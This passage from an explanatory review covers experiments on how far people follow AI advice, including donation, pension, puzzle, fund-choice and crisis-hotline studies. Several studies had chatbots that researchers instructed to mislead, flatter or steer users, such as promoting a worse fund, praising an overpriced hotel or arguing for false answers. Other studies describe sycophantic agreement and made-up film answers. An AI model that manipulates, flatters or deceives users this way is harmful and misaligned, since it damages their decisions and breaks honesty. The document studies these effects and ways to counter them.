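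Participants decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. One group first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 in a live text chat, another with a fellow participant, and a third group decided alone. Of the 572 people in the study, about 420 made this decision and the rest served as advisers. Everyone knew which kind of adviser they were supposed to have.

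After the chat, participants rated whether the adviser was honest and competent, gave its best answers and had their interests at heart. These questions cover both parts of trust, competence and goodwill. The chatbot averaged 5.64 out of 7 and the human advisers 4.35, a gap of 0.92 standard deviations. A typical chatbot user trusted the adviser more than about four in five people who had talked to a human did.

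The average donation was £25.8 after talking to the chatbot, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no adviser. None of the differences was statistically significant. For the two kinds of adviser, the data were about five times as likely if there was no difference in donations as if there was one, which is moderate evidence that the more trusted adviser had no more effect. For the chatbot and no adviser, the ratio was only about 2.4, which is weaker evidence of no difference, and the data are consistent with the chatbot having lowered the average donation by as much as £10 or raised it by about £1.

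What the advisers recommended may explain a good part of this. The chatbot endorsed what the person was planning, openly or by implication, in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When an adviser mostly agrees with people, someone who trusts it completely may donate the same amount as someone who ignores it. When advisers suggested an amount, the average was £36.7 for the chatbot and £35.9 for people. Maier and colleagues also asked the model to make the decision itself, outside any conversation, and it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. If it had urged participants to do the same, their trust might have mattered a great deal.

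Maier and colleagues also compared people who had the same kind of adviser. Among people advised by a human, those who trusted their adviser more were more likely to say that the advice had changed their mind, with a correlation of 0.42. Among chatbot users the correlation was only 0.17, which means that trust accounts for about 3% of the variation in reported change. But only 144 people used the chatbot, so the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.32. The difference between the two correlations is also not statistically significant after correcting for the number of pairs of ratings the researchers compared.

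These correlations don't show that trust changed anyone's mind. People gave their ratings after the chat, so they may have come to trust an adviser because it had made a persuasive point. The correlations also rely on people's own reports of having changed their minds, which may not match whether they changed their donations.

Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed they were talking to one. The results for donations and trust were the same when the researchers counted only those who believed this.

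### How much of a recommendation reaches the final decision

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used two sharply different recommendations to test how much advice changes people's choices. The participants, 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55, divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, saw an AI-generated recommendation and could then revise their choice. The task resembled one they already faced, because all of them had workplace pensions in which they bore the investment risk themselves. A bonus of up to 30,000 won, roughly $20, depended on how the chosen portfolio did in a simulation.

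Half of the participants saw an aggressive recommended portfolio, which put 30% into one very risky product and 20% into another with high past returns. The other half saw a conservative one, which put 40% into the two safest products. Different versions of GPT-4 had produced the two portfolios from the same table of information. The participants knew only that the advice came from an AI system.

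Choi and colleagues call their main measure pass-through. It is the difference between the final choices of people given two different pieces of advice, as a share of the difference between the two pieces of advice. In a simplified example with only two funds, suppose the conservative advice is to put 30% in the risky fund and the aggressive advice is to put in 70%. If people put in an average of 37% after the conservative advice and 52% after the aggressive advice, pass-through is (52 − 37) / (70 − 30) = 37.5%.

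With eleven products, each portfolio is a list of eleven percentages, so the researchers place it on a line between the two recommendations:

position of portfolio p = (A − C) · (p − C) / |A − C|²

Here A is the aggressive recommendation and C the conservative one. The dot means multiplying the two lists of differences product by product and adding up the results, and the denominator is the sum of the squared differences between A and C. The conservative recommendation is at position 0 and the aggressive one at position 1. A portfolio can fall outside this range, so someone who put everything into the safest product would be at −0.44. Pass-through is the difference between the average final positions of the two groups.

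Because the recommendations were randomly assigned, changes of mind that people would have had anyway should be equally common in both groups and cancel out, whereas the weight of advice includes them. But everyone got advice, so the experiment can't show what participants would have chosen without it.

Pass-through was 37% (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). Of the participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation they had seen. Those who revised covered about half the distance on average, a weight of advice of 0.51. The average falls to 0.41 if participants who changed nothing are counted as zero. The recommendation a participant had not seen had no detectable effect on their changes, so people weren't just moving towards the sort of portfolio any AI might suggest. A short written rationale did not reliably change pass-through.

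| | Aggressive minus conservative advice | Difference in final portfolios | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual return | 3.12 points | 1.22 points | 39% |
| Volatility (standard deviation) | 6.26 points | 2.15 points | 34% |
| Share in high-risk products | 40 points | 13.7 points | 34% |
| Number of products held | −3 | −0.84 | 28% |
| Sharpe ratio | −0.071 | 0.012 | none detectable |

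The Sharpe ratio in the last row measures risk-adjusted performance as the expected return above that of a safe investment, divided by volatility. The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their Sharpe ratios. The two recommendations had similar ratios, so following one rather than the other would have made little difference. Choi and colleagues assume that the products' returns are unrelated, and the ranking of the two recommendations reverses if the returns move together slightly.

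The experiment provides less evidence about trust. Choi and colleagues measured attitudes to AI, and pass-through barely changed when they adjusted for these along with age, risk tolerance and other characteristics. But both recommendations went to similar mixes of people, so the adjustment would leave average pass-through about the same even if people who liked AI followed it much more closely than people who didn't.

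People's opinions of their own work did correlate with following the advice. After the task, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but only 3% had such a portfolio. Those who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They changed their portfolios just as much, but less of the change was toward the recommendation. They may have believed this all along, or they may have rejected the advice first and then convinced themselves that their own portfolio was better. If the belief came first, people's confidence in the adviser could matter mainly relative to their confidence in themselves, which few trust questionnaires measure.

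### Where the source or the pay made a difference

Other experiments did find that people use advice differently depending on its source. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes one study in which people received financial advice from a romantic partner, an AI system, or a partner who had used AI. They were equally likely to follow the partner with or without AI, and preferred both to the AI alone. Emotional trust seemed to drive the difference. Most of these experiments instead used unknown human advisers, whom participants have no particular reason to care about. The gap in trust between a stranger and an AI may be too small to affect behaviour.

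The source of advice can also matter more when people are unsure. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports two experiments in which people took longer to judge advice from an AI than from a person. In the second, they also agreed with the AI less often on difficult cases. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for and against the advice until the evidence reaches a threshold, and found that the threshold was higher for AI advice. So people seem to have been more careful with AI advice, though on easy cases the extra care took time without detectably changing how often they agreed.

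Paying participants doesn't always remove the effect of the source. In three paid experiments on stock forecasts, investors moved their expectations towards an analyst's forecast, but less so if the analyst had used AI. This is hard to reconcile with Musso and Kappes's results, since both involved investments and real payments. The results may differ because investors have very little besides the source by which to judge a forecast, but can check a recommendation about a particular investment against the information on the screen.

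In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner and colleagues asked almost 1,500 people to estimate prices with the help of an algorithm. Participants relied on it more when their pay depended on their performance than when it was fixed. Describing the algorithm as also drawing on human expertise increased its use too, especially among people on fixed pay. Perhaps people who are paid for performance attend more closely to the advice and are less easily swayed by how the algorithm is described.

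The American Marketing Association's meta-analysis *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* suggests the opposite. It separates studies in which people only evaluate advice from those in which they must decide whether to follow it, and finds a strong preference for human advice in the second group. If having to act made people care less about the source, that preference should have been weaker. Having to act on advice doesn't necessarily mean having money at stake, but the result is a good reason not to generalize from the paid investment experiments.

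A label can change how competent or well-intentioned an adviser seems. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of such studies, concludes that people use AI advice more when they think the adviser is an expert. In one retirement investment task in the review, use of the advice also depended on whether people trusted the firm behind the AI and thought the firm was competent. Doubts about goodwill may matter less. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, told some participants that the chatbot advising them on two index funds came from a bank with an interest in their choice. This did not change the chatbot's influence, even when it promoted the worse fund.

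*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's replies to moral dilemmas with those of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. Readers found them about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's when they had to choose. As the title indicates, trust depended on both the quality of the advice and whether people knew its source.

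### Influence that people don't notice or don't want

People's own reports are a poor guide to whether advice influenced them. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), participants read advice from ChatGPT that argued either for or against sacrificing one life to save five, then judged whether the sacrifice would be right. Their judgements shifted towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgement without the advice.

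This makes the weak correlation in the donation experiment harder to interpret, because the experiment relied on people's own reports of having changed their minds. Trust could be more or less strongly correlated with actual changes. It also means that a person who sincerely says she doesn't trust chatbots and never lets them influence her may be influenced by them without realizing it.

Advice can also affect people who turn it down. In an experiment with 440 people, AI advice that conflicted with a participant's own answer lowered their confidence in that answer, most of all among those who rejected the advice. If a chatbot told the woman with the headache that she didn't need to see a doctor, she might still keep her appointment but play down her symptoms. In the donation experiment, where the chatbot almost never challenged anyone, people's confidence in their decisions was about the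 same with and without an adviser.

### Does trust hardly matter?

The investment experiments give fairly good evidence that people can use an AI's advice as much as a stranger's while saying they would prefer the stranger. Showing that people who trust AI follow it no more closely than people who don't takes more data. A study needs nearly 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, and nearly 200 for a correlation of 0.2. With 200 people advised by an AI, researchers would detect a correlation of 0.1 less than a third of the time. So the results rule out a strong link between trust and following in these tasks, but the experiments could easily have missed a weak one. A weak link might still change many decisions, because so many people now use chatbots.

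Most of these researchers also measured trust without changing it, which could hide its effect. Suppose people who know a lot about investing trust AI more, because they use it at work, but also need its advice less. Their trust would make them more likely to follow the advice, but their knowledge would make them less likely to. The two effects could cancel out, and trust would look irrelevant even though raising any one person's trust would make them follow more. To test this, an experimenter would have to raise or lower trust at random, for example by showing some people the adviser's past mistakes, and then give everyone the same advice. Dietvorst and colleagues did something close to this, and it changed which forecaster people chose. Greubel and colleagues' disclosure about the bank was also close, but it changed nothing. Neither result settles whether trust affects following, because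 seeing an adviser fail gives people a good reason to think it less accurate, and the disclosure may not have lowered anyone's trust by much.

The tasks were also short and the stakes low. A person who loses $20 on an imaginary pension has no reason to remember who advised her. With a real pension, she might find out after a year that the advice was bad, trust the chatbot less and stop asking it. Even Musso and Kappes's games, which had around 30 rounds, don't cover anything like this.

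Perhaps the biggest limitation is that participants received the advice whether they wanted it or not, while outside the laboratory people first have to ask for it. In Musso and Kappes's experiments, people with low trust were more likely to say they preferred a human adviser, but the researchers then assigned advisers at random. Suppose that people who trust chatbots ask one about 60% of their money decisions, that people who distrust them ask about 20%, and that both groups give the advice a weight of 0.43 when they read it. Over all their decisions, the average weight is 0.6 × 0.43 = 0.26 for the first group and 0.2 × 0.43 = 0.09 for the second. Trust would then make chatbots three times as influential, but an experiment that gave everyone the advice would show no effect of trust.

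In practice, the gap in asking for advice may be smaller. According to SecurityLab, Kappes notes that younger people use AI more than older people do, despite viewing it more negatively. Without a chatbot, many users would also ask nobody, rather than a financial adviser or doctor they trust more.

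## Experiments with correct and incorrect advice

Most experiments in the previous section measured how much advice changed people's decisions, but few could show whether people were right to change them. To show that, an experimenter has to control when the advice is correct. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A third of them worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

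This design lets researchers count over-reliance and under-reliance separately. If people with a wrong chatbot do worse than people working alone, some of them must have given up answers they could have got right. If people read a correct answer and still submit a wrong one, they have under-relied. The random errors also matter because, outside the laboratory, chatbots probably make more mistakes on hard questions, and so do people. Without randomization, comparing good and bad advice would partly mean comparing easy and hard questions.

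This method predates chatbots. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit. The gauges were always right. Some students also had a computerised aid that was usually right, but sometimes failed to announce an event or recommended an action that the gauges contradicted. Students with the aid missed events that students without it noticed, and they often followed the wrong recommendations. These are the errors of omission and commission described in the first section. Most of the newer chatbot experiments study only whether people accept wrong answers, and participants usually have only their own judgement to check the answers against.

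### Accepting wrong advice

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles, and then followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. Many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without the chatbot, so the 79.8% overstates its influence, and the fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), even though it was wrong about half the time.

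Access to a chatbot can also make people less willing to admit they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People rarely write about such details online, so the language model made up answers and was almost always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with AI got 9.2%. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 with AI in the experiment that measured it.

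In the first of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. When the advice appeared automatically, people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI, so advice affected people even when they didn't have to seek it out. The number of right answers fell by two-thirds. It would have stayed the same if the AI had only replaced "I don't know" with bad guesses, so people must also have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

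Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has a fair reason to believe it about a uniform, and it is hard to call her careless if it happens to be wrong this time.

That defence is weaker when people can see the right answer for themselves. In four studies reported in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) asked 1,445 online workers to classify simple images, using a method from research on social conformity. People could do the task perfectly without help, but a substantial share still accepted incorrect advice from an AI. Discomfort at disagreeing with the AI explained part of this, so some people may have followed advice they didn't believe.

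The effects of bad advice can also outlast the advice. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), psychology students diagnosed an imaginary disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. The AI labelled 50 of the 60 pictures correctly but mislabelled the other ten, in which the colours were split 60 to 40. Students with the AI misjudged an average of 2.21 of those ten, about three times the average of 0.69 for students without it. In a further experiment, people who had worked with the AI went on making its errors after the researchers took it away, an effect that researchers can detect only if they keep testing people once the advice has stopped.

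Even random advice can be persuasive. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) describes experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues on simulated drone strikes. Participants briefly saw eight photos, each marked as an ally or an enemy, then had to recall the mark on one of them. After they chose, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. People became more confident when it agreed, and changed their minds about two-thirds of the time when it disagreed. Their overall accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. If they had switched equally often whether they were right or wrong, it would have fallen only to about 57%, so either they gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones or the published figures are loosely rounded.

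### The same chatbot giving good and bad advice

The fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, in which disclosing the bank's interest made no difference, gives the clearest comparison of good and bad advice about money. Participants first decided how many units of their income to invest in each period, from 15 to 100. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One charged a low commission on each purchase and a high management fee, and the other charged a high commission and a low management fee. The first fund was better for anyone investing up to 66 units and the second for anyone investing more, whatever happened to the index, so the right choice didn't depend on a person's taste for risk.

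Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. The share rose to 87.2% when the chatbot promoted that fund and fell to 34.4% when it promoted the other. Other participants had human advisers, who earned a commission if the investor chose the fund they promoted.

These figures can show how well people told good advice from bad. If advice never pushed anyone away from the option it favoured, we can use the rise in accuracy with good advice to calculate the share of wrong answers it corrected, and the fall with bad advice to calculate the share of right answers it made wrong. These shares are the two adoption rates in the accuracy formula.

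| Task and adviser | Right alone | Right with good advice | Right with bad advice | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, chatbot | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 46% | 31% |
| Funds, chatbot | 63.7% | 87.2% | 34.4% | 65% | 46% |
| Funds, bank's chatbot | 63.7% | 90.0% | 35.2% | 72% | 45% |
| Funds, ordinary person | 63.7% | 80.1% | 48.8% | 45% | 23% |
| Funds, financial adviser | 63.7% | 82.2% | 38.4% | 51% | 40% |
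| Films, chatbot | 27.5% | – | 9.2% | – | 67% |

People had some ability to tell good advice from bad. In every row with both kinds of advice, the share of wrong answers that good advice corrected was larger than the share of right answers that bad advice spoiled. The chatbots were more persuasive than an ordinary person whether the advice was good or bad, but people were not clearly better at judging the chatbots' advice than the person's. The gap between the last two columns is 19 and 27 points for the chatbots and 22 for the ordinary person.

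Being good at the task didn't protect people from bad advice either. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the right fund without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the wrong one. Some of them may have been using a simple rule that happened to be correct for them, such as picking the lower management fee, and it is easy to argue someone out of a rule like that.

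### Rejecting good advice

People sometimes don't use advice that would have helped them. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people got 29% of the puzzles wrong when the chatbot was set up to give the right answer. Most of these errors probably happened when people hadn't seen that answer, because they opened the chat for only 54% of these puzzles and rejected only 7% of the right answers they read.

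*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an AI's advice and turned it down. Participants made eight decisions on matters such as credit cards and retirement plans, each with two good options and two or three bad ones. The AI recommended only good options. One group received advice on every decision. The other group learned that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and it gave no advice on two decisions that the researchers had picked at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and participants never found out whether their choices were right.

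The result depended on how skilled people thought they were. Of the 455 participants, the 115 who rated their financial skills highest switched to the recommended option 38.2% of the time when the AI always gave advice and 53.3% when it sometimes gave none. Everyone else switched 73.4% of the time when it always gave advice and 68.1% when it sometimes gave none, a difference that could be due to chance. The quality of people's first answers didn't predict the pattern.

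Many of the refusals did no harm because the person had already picked the other good option. But self-rated experts also turned down advice when their first choice was bad. In those cases, their acceptance rate fell from 57% early on to 41% later when the AI always gave advice, but rose from 61% to 67% when it sometimes gave none. These figures come from only 182 decisions, so they are quite uncertain.

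Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires people who feel able to decide for themselves. The self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points. The silences didn't make them more confident in the AI's recommendations, so people can become more willing to follow an adviser without a measurable increase in trust. Because the AI was never wrong, the experiment can't show whether the silences would also have made these people accept more bad advice. A real system might stay silent when unsure, which would improve the advice it did give.

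*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Performance tended to fall below that level when the AI was better alone and rise above it when the person was. The fund experiment fits this pattern. When asked directly, the model identified the better fund 99% of the time, but only 87% of the people it steered towards that fund chose it.

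Shaw and Nave's more recent but much narrower synthesis covers their own three experiments, which together had 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers. In all three, access to the chatbot helped when the chatbot was right and hurt when it was wrong.

### Trust and being misled

These experiments show a stronger link between trust and following advice than the experiments in the previous section. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and were more likely to accept its wrong answers, with about 3.5 times the odds of accepting one for each additional standard deviation of trust. Among Vicente and Matute's students who had the AI, the number of its errors they repeated correlated with their confidence in medical AI in general (0.47) and with how accurate they thought this AI was (0.56).

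But as in the donation experiment, people gave these ratings after the task. A student who noticed the AI mislabelling pictures would repeat fewer of its errors and trust it less, which could produce the whole correlation even if trust didn't affect what people did. This might also explain why the donation and investment experiments found weaker links, since the advice there contained few obvious mistakes.

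*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to changing trust at random. In it, 123 students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers gave it. The researchers randomly assigned each student an assistant that was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the assistant always argued against the student's own answer to a question they had been unsure about.

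Students switched to the assistant's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate that students this unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. So students followed the assistant less often when its record was worse, but it still had some influence after being wrong four times out of four.

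After the last conversation, the students rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant in a real situation. The assistant that had started with four errors scored 2.5 out of 7, and the one that had started with four right answers scored 4.1. Most students had just followed an adviser they said they would probably not follow. They also thought the unreliable assistant was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them, although it had been told to. People may find it easier to learn whether an adviser is competent than whether it means well.

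In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a bare hint, such as "The correct answer is A". The adviser's good record made people more willing to follow the hint, and this increase did not differ significantly from the increase with conversations. This suggests people were mostly learning how often the adviser was right, which is the competence half of trust.

People could learn whether to trust an assistant only with feedback. The paper reports that people who received feedback followed an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Feedback on some chatbot advice, such as how to invest a pension, may take decades to arrive. Even with feedback, people judged an assistant by its record and hardly at all by its arguments. In the last conversation of the first experiment, students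 accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones (82% and 76%), though the difference could be due to chance. When an assistant that had been right four times argued for a false answer, 96% accepted it.

### Stakes, time and conversational style

To show that a remedy improves discrimination (people's ability to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice), an experiment has to include both kinds. If all the advice is incorrect, people who reject more of it may just be following less advice of any kind.

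In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people were more careful when they won 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the experiment that introduced these payments, people asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 without payments, and the share of right answers rose from 10% to 17%. In two later experiments, payments helped people with AI but not people without it, so the gain probably came from using the AI less. Even with payments, people with AI got far fewer answers right than people without it. Because nearly all the advice was bad, these experiments show only that people used the advice less.

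Skitka, Mosier and Burdick similarly found in 2000 that people who were accountable for their accuracy accepted fewer wrong recommendations from an automated aid. Liel and Zalmanson's participants also gave in to the AI less often when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life. Again, though, these results are about wrong advice.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment included right and wrong advice, and combined payment for each correct answer with feedback. The combination improved performance, especially when the chatbot was right, though wrong advice still did harm. This is better evidence that people were telling right advice from wrong, because people who had become suspicious of all advice would have gained less from the right answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, and Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback alone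 can have a considerable effect.

People don't always resist AI advice much when the stakes are high. In the experiments that UC Merced describes, researchers showed participants pictures of civilians and of the destruction after drone strikes, and asked them to treat the simulation as real. Interviews suggested that they did, but they still changed their minds two-thirds of the time. There was no comparison group with less at stake, so we can't tell whether the pictures made participants more careful.

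Time pressure may make people worse at telling right advice from wrong. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per puzzle, those who consulted the chatbot followed 67% of its right answers and 72% of its wrong ones, compared with 80% and 75% without a limit. But the change in the gap between the two rates was not statistically significant, and the researchers counted running out of time as a wrong answer. The main finding is therefore that people followed wrong advice about as often with the time limit as without it.

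*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people put a question to a supposed health assistant that always gave false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the claims more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar didn't test whether a conversational manner makes true claims more credible to the same extent. If it does, it would make people more likely to follow advice, whether or not it is correct.

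Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI changed far more answers than a bare hint. Of the tactics they examined in the transcripts, flattery was most strongly associated with success.

Flattery and agreement can also mislead people when everything a chatbot says is true. In an experiment reported in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one told to supply evidence for whatever the person already believed. With either one, fewer people found the rule, and people grew more confident. The evidence was real but one-sided. Because such a chatbot gives no false answer to reject, the usual way of counting over-reliance would miss the harm.

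### Explanations and answering first

Explanations don't always help people judge advice. The chatbots in the puzzle experiment explained their wrong answers, and most people who read those answers accepted them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations even when these were wrong. It also cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance, but only if checking the explanation took less effort than doing the task. An explanation of a monthly budget can help because anyone can add up the figures, but a reader without medical training often has no quick way to check an explanation of why one treatment is better than another.

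In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that people were better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones when an AI system phrased its explanation as a question than when it explained its verdict or gave no feedback. Questions may help because people have to check for flaws themselves.

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such measures cognitive forcing functions. For example, a system can delay its recommendation or show it only after the person has given an answer. These measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. That alone doesn't show that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, because people who have just committed to an answer, or who have to wait for advice, may also pass up correct advice.

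Later results have been mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, and three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments and in the drone simulation also answered before they heard any advice, but most of them still gave up their answers. Answering first may help more when people are confident in their answer, since Jones and colleagues found that confident people were harder to persuade.

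### Checks and warnings

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people verify what a chatbot told them. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking it, which was optional for some and compulsory for the rest. According to McVerry, the icon alone had no effect, but people who clicked a button became more sceptical and were less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked it.

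People who choose to check are probably more sceptical already, so the button may not explain all of their advantage. The compulsory version avoids this problem. Because all the information was false, the experiment shows that people followed bad advice less often, but not that they got better at telling good advice from bad. Verification should in principle help with that too, because a check that works confirms true claims as well as exposing false ones, but testing this would require both kinds of claim.

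Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings that appear during a conversation. They had 150 people use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot tried to steer them at ten points, for instance by flattering them before making a suggestion or by praising an overpriced hotel. A separate program monitored the chat. For some participants, a cartoon dog barked when the program detected manipulation, and a message prompted them to think again.

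| Type of help | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning made a statistically significant difference. Half of the people who got no help chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. Having to reply in writing didn't add to the benefit and may have reduced it. The experiment had only 30 people in each group, so it could easily have missed moderate effects of the other measures.

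The warnings changed what people did without making them more aware of manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones, and people with warnings flagged no more than people without. Participants who trusted AI more tended to follow more of the steered suggestions, with a correlation of 0.22. They also rated their trust at the end, after some of them had seen warnings.

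It is unclear whether the warnings helped people tell good suggestions from bad ones, because the researchers scored only the suggestions the chatbot was steering people towards. The program also raised about four false alarms per person, which may have led people to turn down some good suggestions. Following a steered suggestion wasn't always a mistake either, since a restaurant can be a good choice even if the chatbot flattered the user before recommending it. The hotel is better evidence, because the listings showed that it was the worse choice.

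General warnings at the start may help less. Jones and colleagues told their students the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, and participants in the drone simulation knew the robot's abilities were limited. Neither experiment had a group without the warning, so its effect is unknown, but there was clearly still a lot of over-reliance in both.

### How often is the advice wrong?

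One objection to these experiments is that current AI systems are wrong far less often than the advisers in them. The AI was wrong in about half of the cases in the puzzle, fund and drone experiments, and in nearly all of them in the film experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These often answered correctly, and the hardest question was the only one they all got wrong. Researchers have a practical reason to include so many errors, since a chatbot that was wrong 2% of the time would give only about 20 wrong answers to 100 people asking ten questions each.

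The results can still show how accurate a chatbot has to be before access to it improves people's decisions. Suppose people respond to good and bad advice exactly as they did in an experiment, and only the share of good advice changes. Access then breaks even when

share of advice that is right = loss from bad advice / (gain from good advice + loss from bad advice)

On the puzzles, advice would leave average accuracy unchanged if the chatbot were right 36% of the time, which is 14.3 / (25.2 + 14.3). For the fund choice with the neutral chatbot, the break-even point is 55%. A chatbot that was right 95% of the time would raise accuracy on the puzzles from 46% to 69%. People's readiness to follow advice therefore looks alarming in an experiment with many errors, but it would serve most people well with a good chatbot.

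The chatbot has to be more accurate to help people who already do well by themselves. Those who invested 67 units or more gained only 7.3 points from good advice and lost 39.3 from bad advice, so the chatbot would have to be right 84% of the time to help them. For those who invested less, and mostly chose the wrong fund by themselves, it would only have to be right 21% of the time.

But people may behave differently when errors are rare, because they have less reason to check and less practice at spotting mistakes. In the last conversation of Jones and colleagues' experiment, 96% of students accepted a false answer from an assistant that had always been right until then, compared with 71% if it had been right half the time. Vicente and Matute kept the AI's errors out of the first ten pictures so that students would come to trust it. People might follow nearly every mistake a very reliable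 chatbot made, although it would make far fewer. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong would then overstate the total harm but understate the harm done by each error.

Some errors also do more harm than others. If one bad pension recommendation loses someone as much as 30 good ones gain her, a chatbot that is right 95% of the time will leave her worse off, because she receives only 19 good recommendations for every bad one.

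A model's error rate also differs from how often it gives bad advice. The chatbot in Greubel and colleagues' experiment could almost always identify the better fund, but it promoted the worse one when instructed to. A more capable model would not necessarily help the customer there, and might well promote the worse fund more persuasively.

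## Experiments comparing information, recommendations and orders

The chatbots in the previous section mostly told people which answer to choose. They could instead have only mentioned a relevant fact, or firmly told people what to do. If firmer wording makes people follow more advice of every kind, gentler wording would help protect them from bad advice but also reduce how much they benefit from good advice.

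### Recommending the police or flagging a risk

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) ran the clearest test so far of how the wording of AI advice matters, in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read summaries of eight calls to an imaginary crisis hotline, each about a man having a mental health emergency. Participants had to either send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as Caucasian or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

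One group decided without AI. The other four groups saw output from a language model, which was either biased or unbiased and gave either recommendations or flags. A recommendation read "our model thinks you should call for police help", and a flag read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model favoured medical help, the recommendation groups saw a recommendation for it and the flag groups saw no flag. The biased model was much more likely to favour police help if the man was African-American or Muslim. The researchers built it by training GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 2,000 short example sentences.

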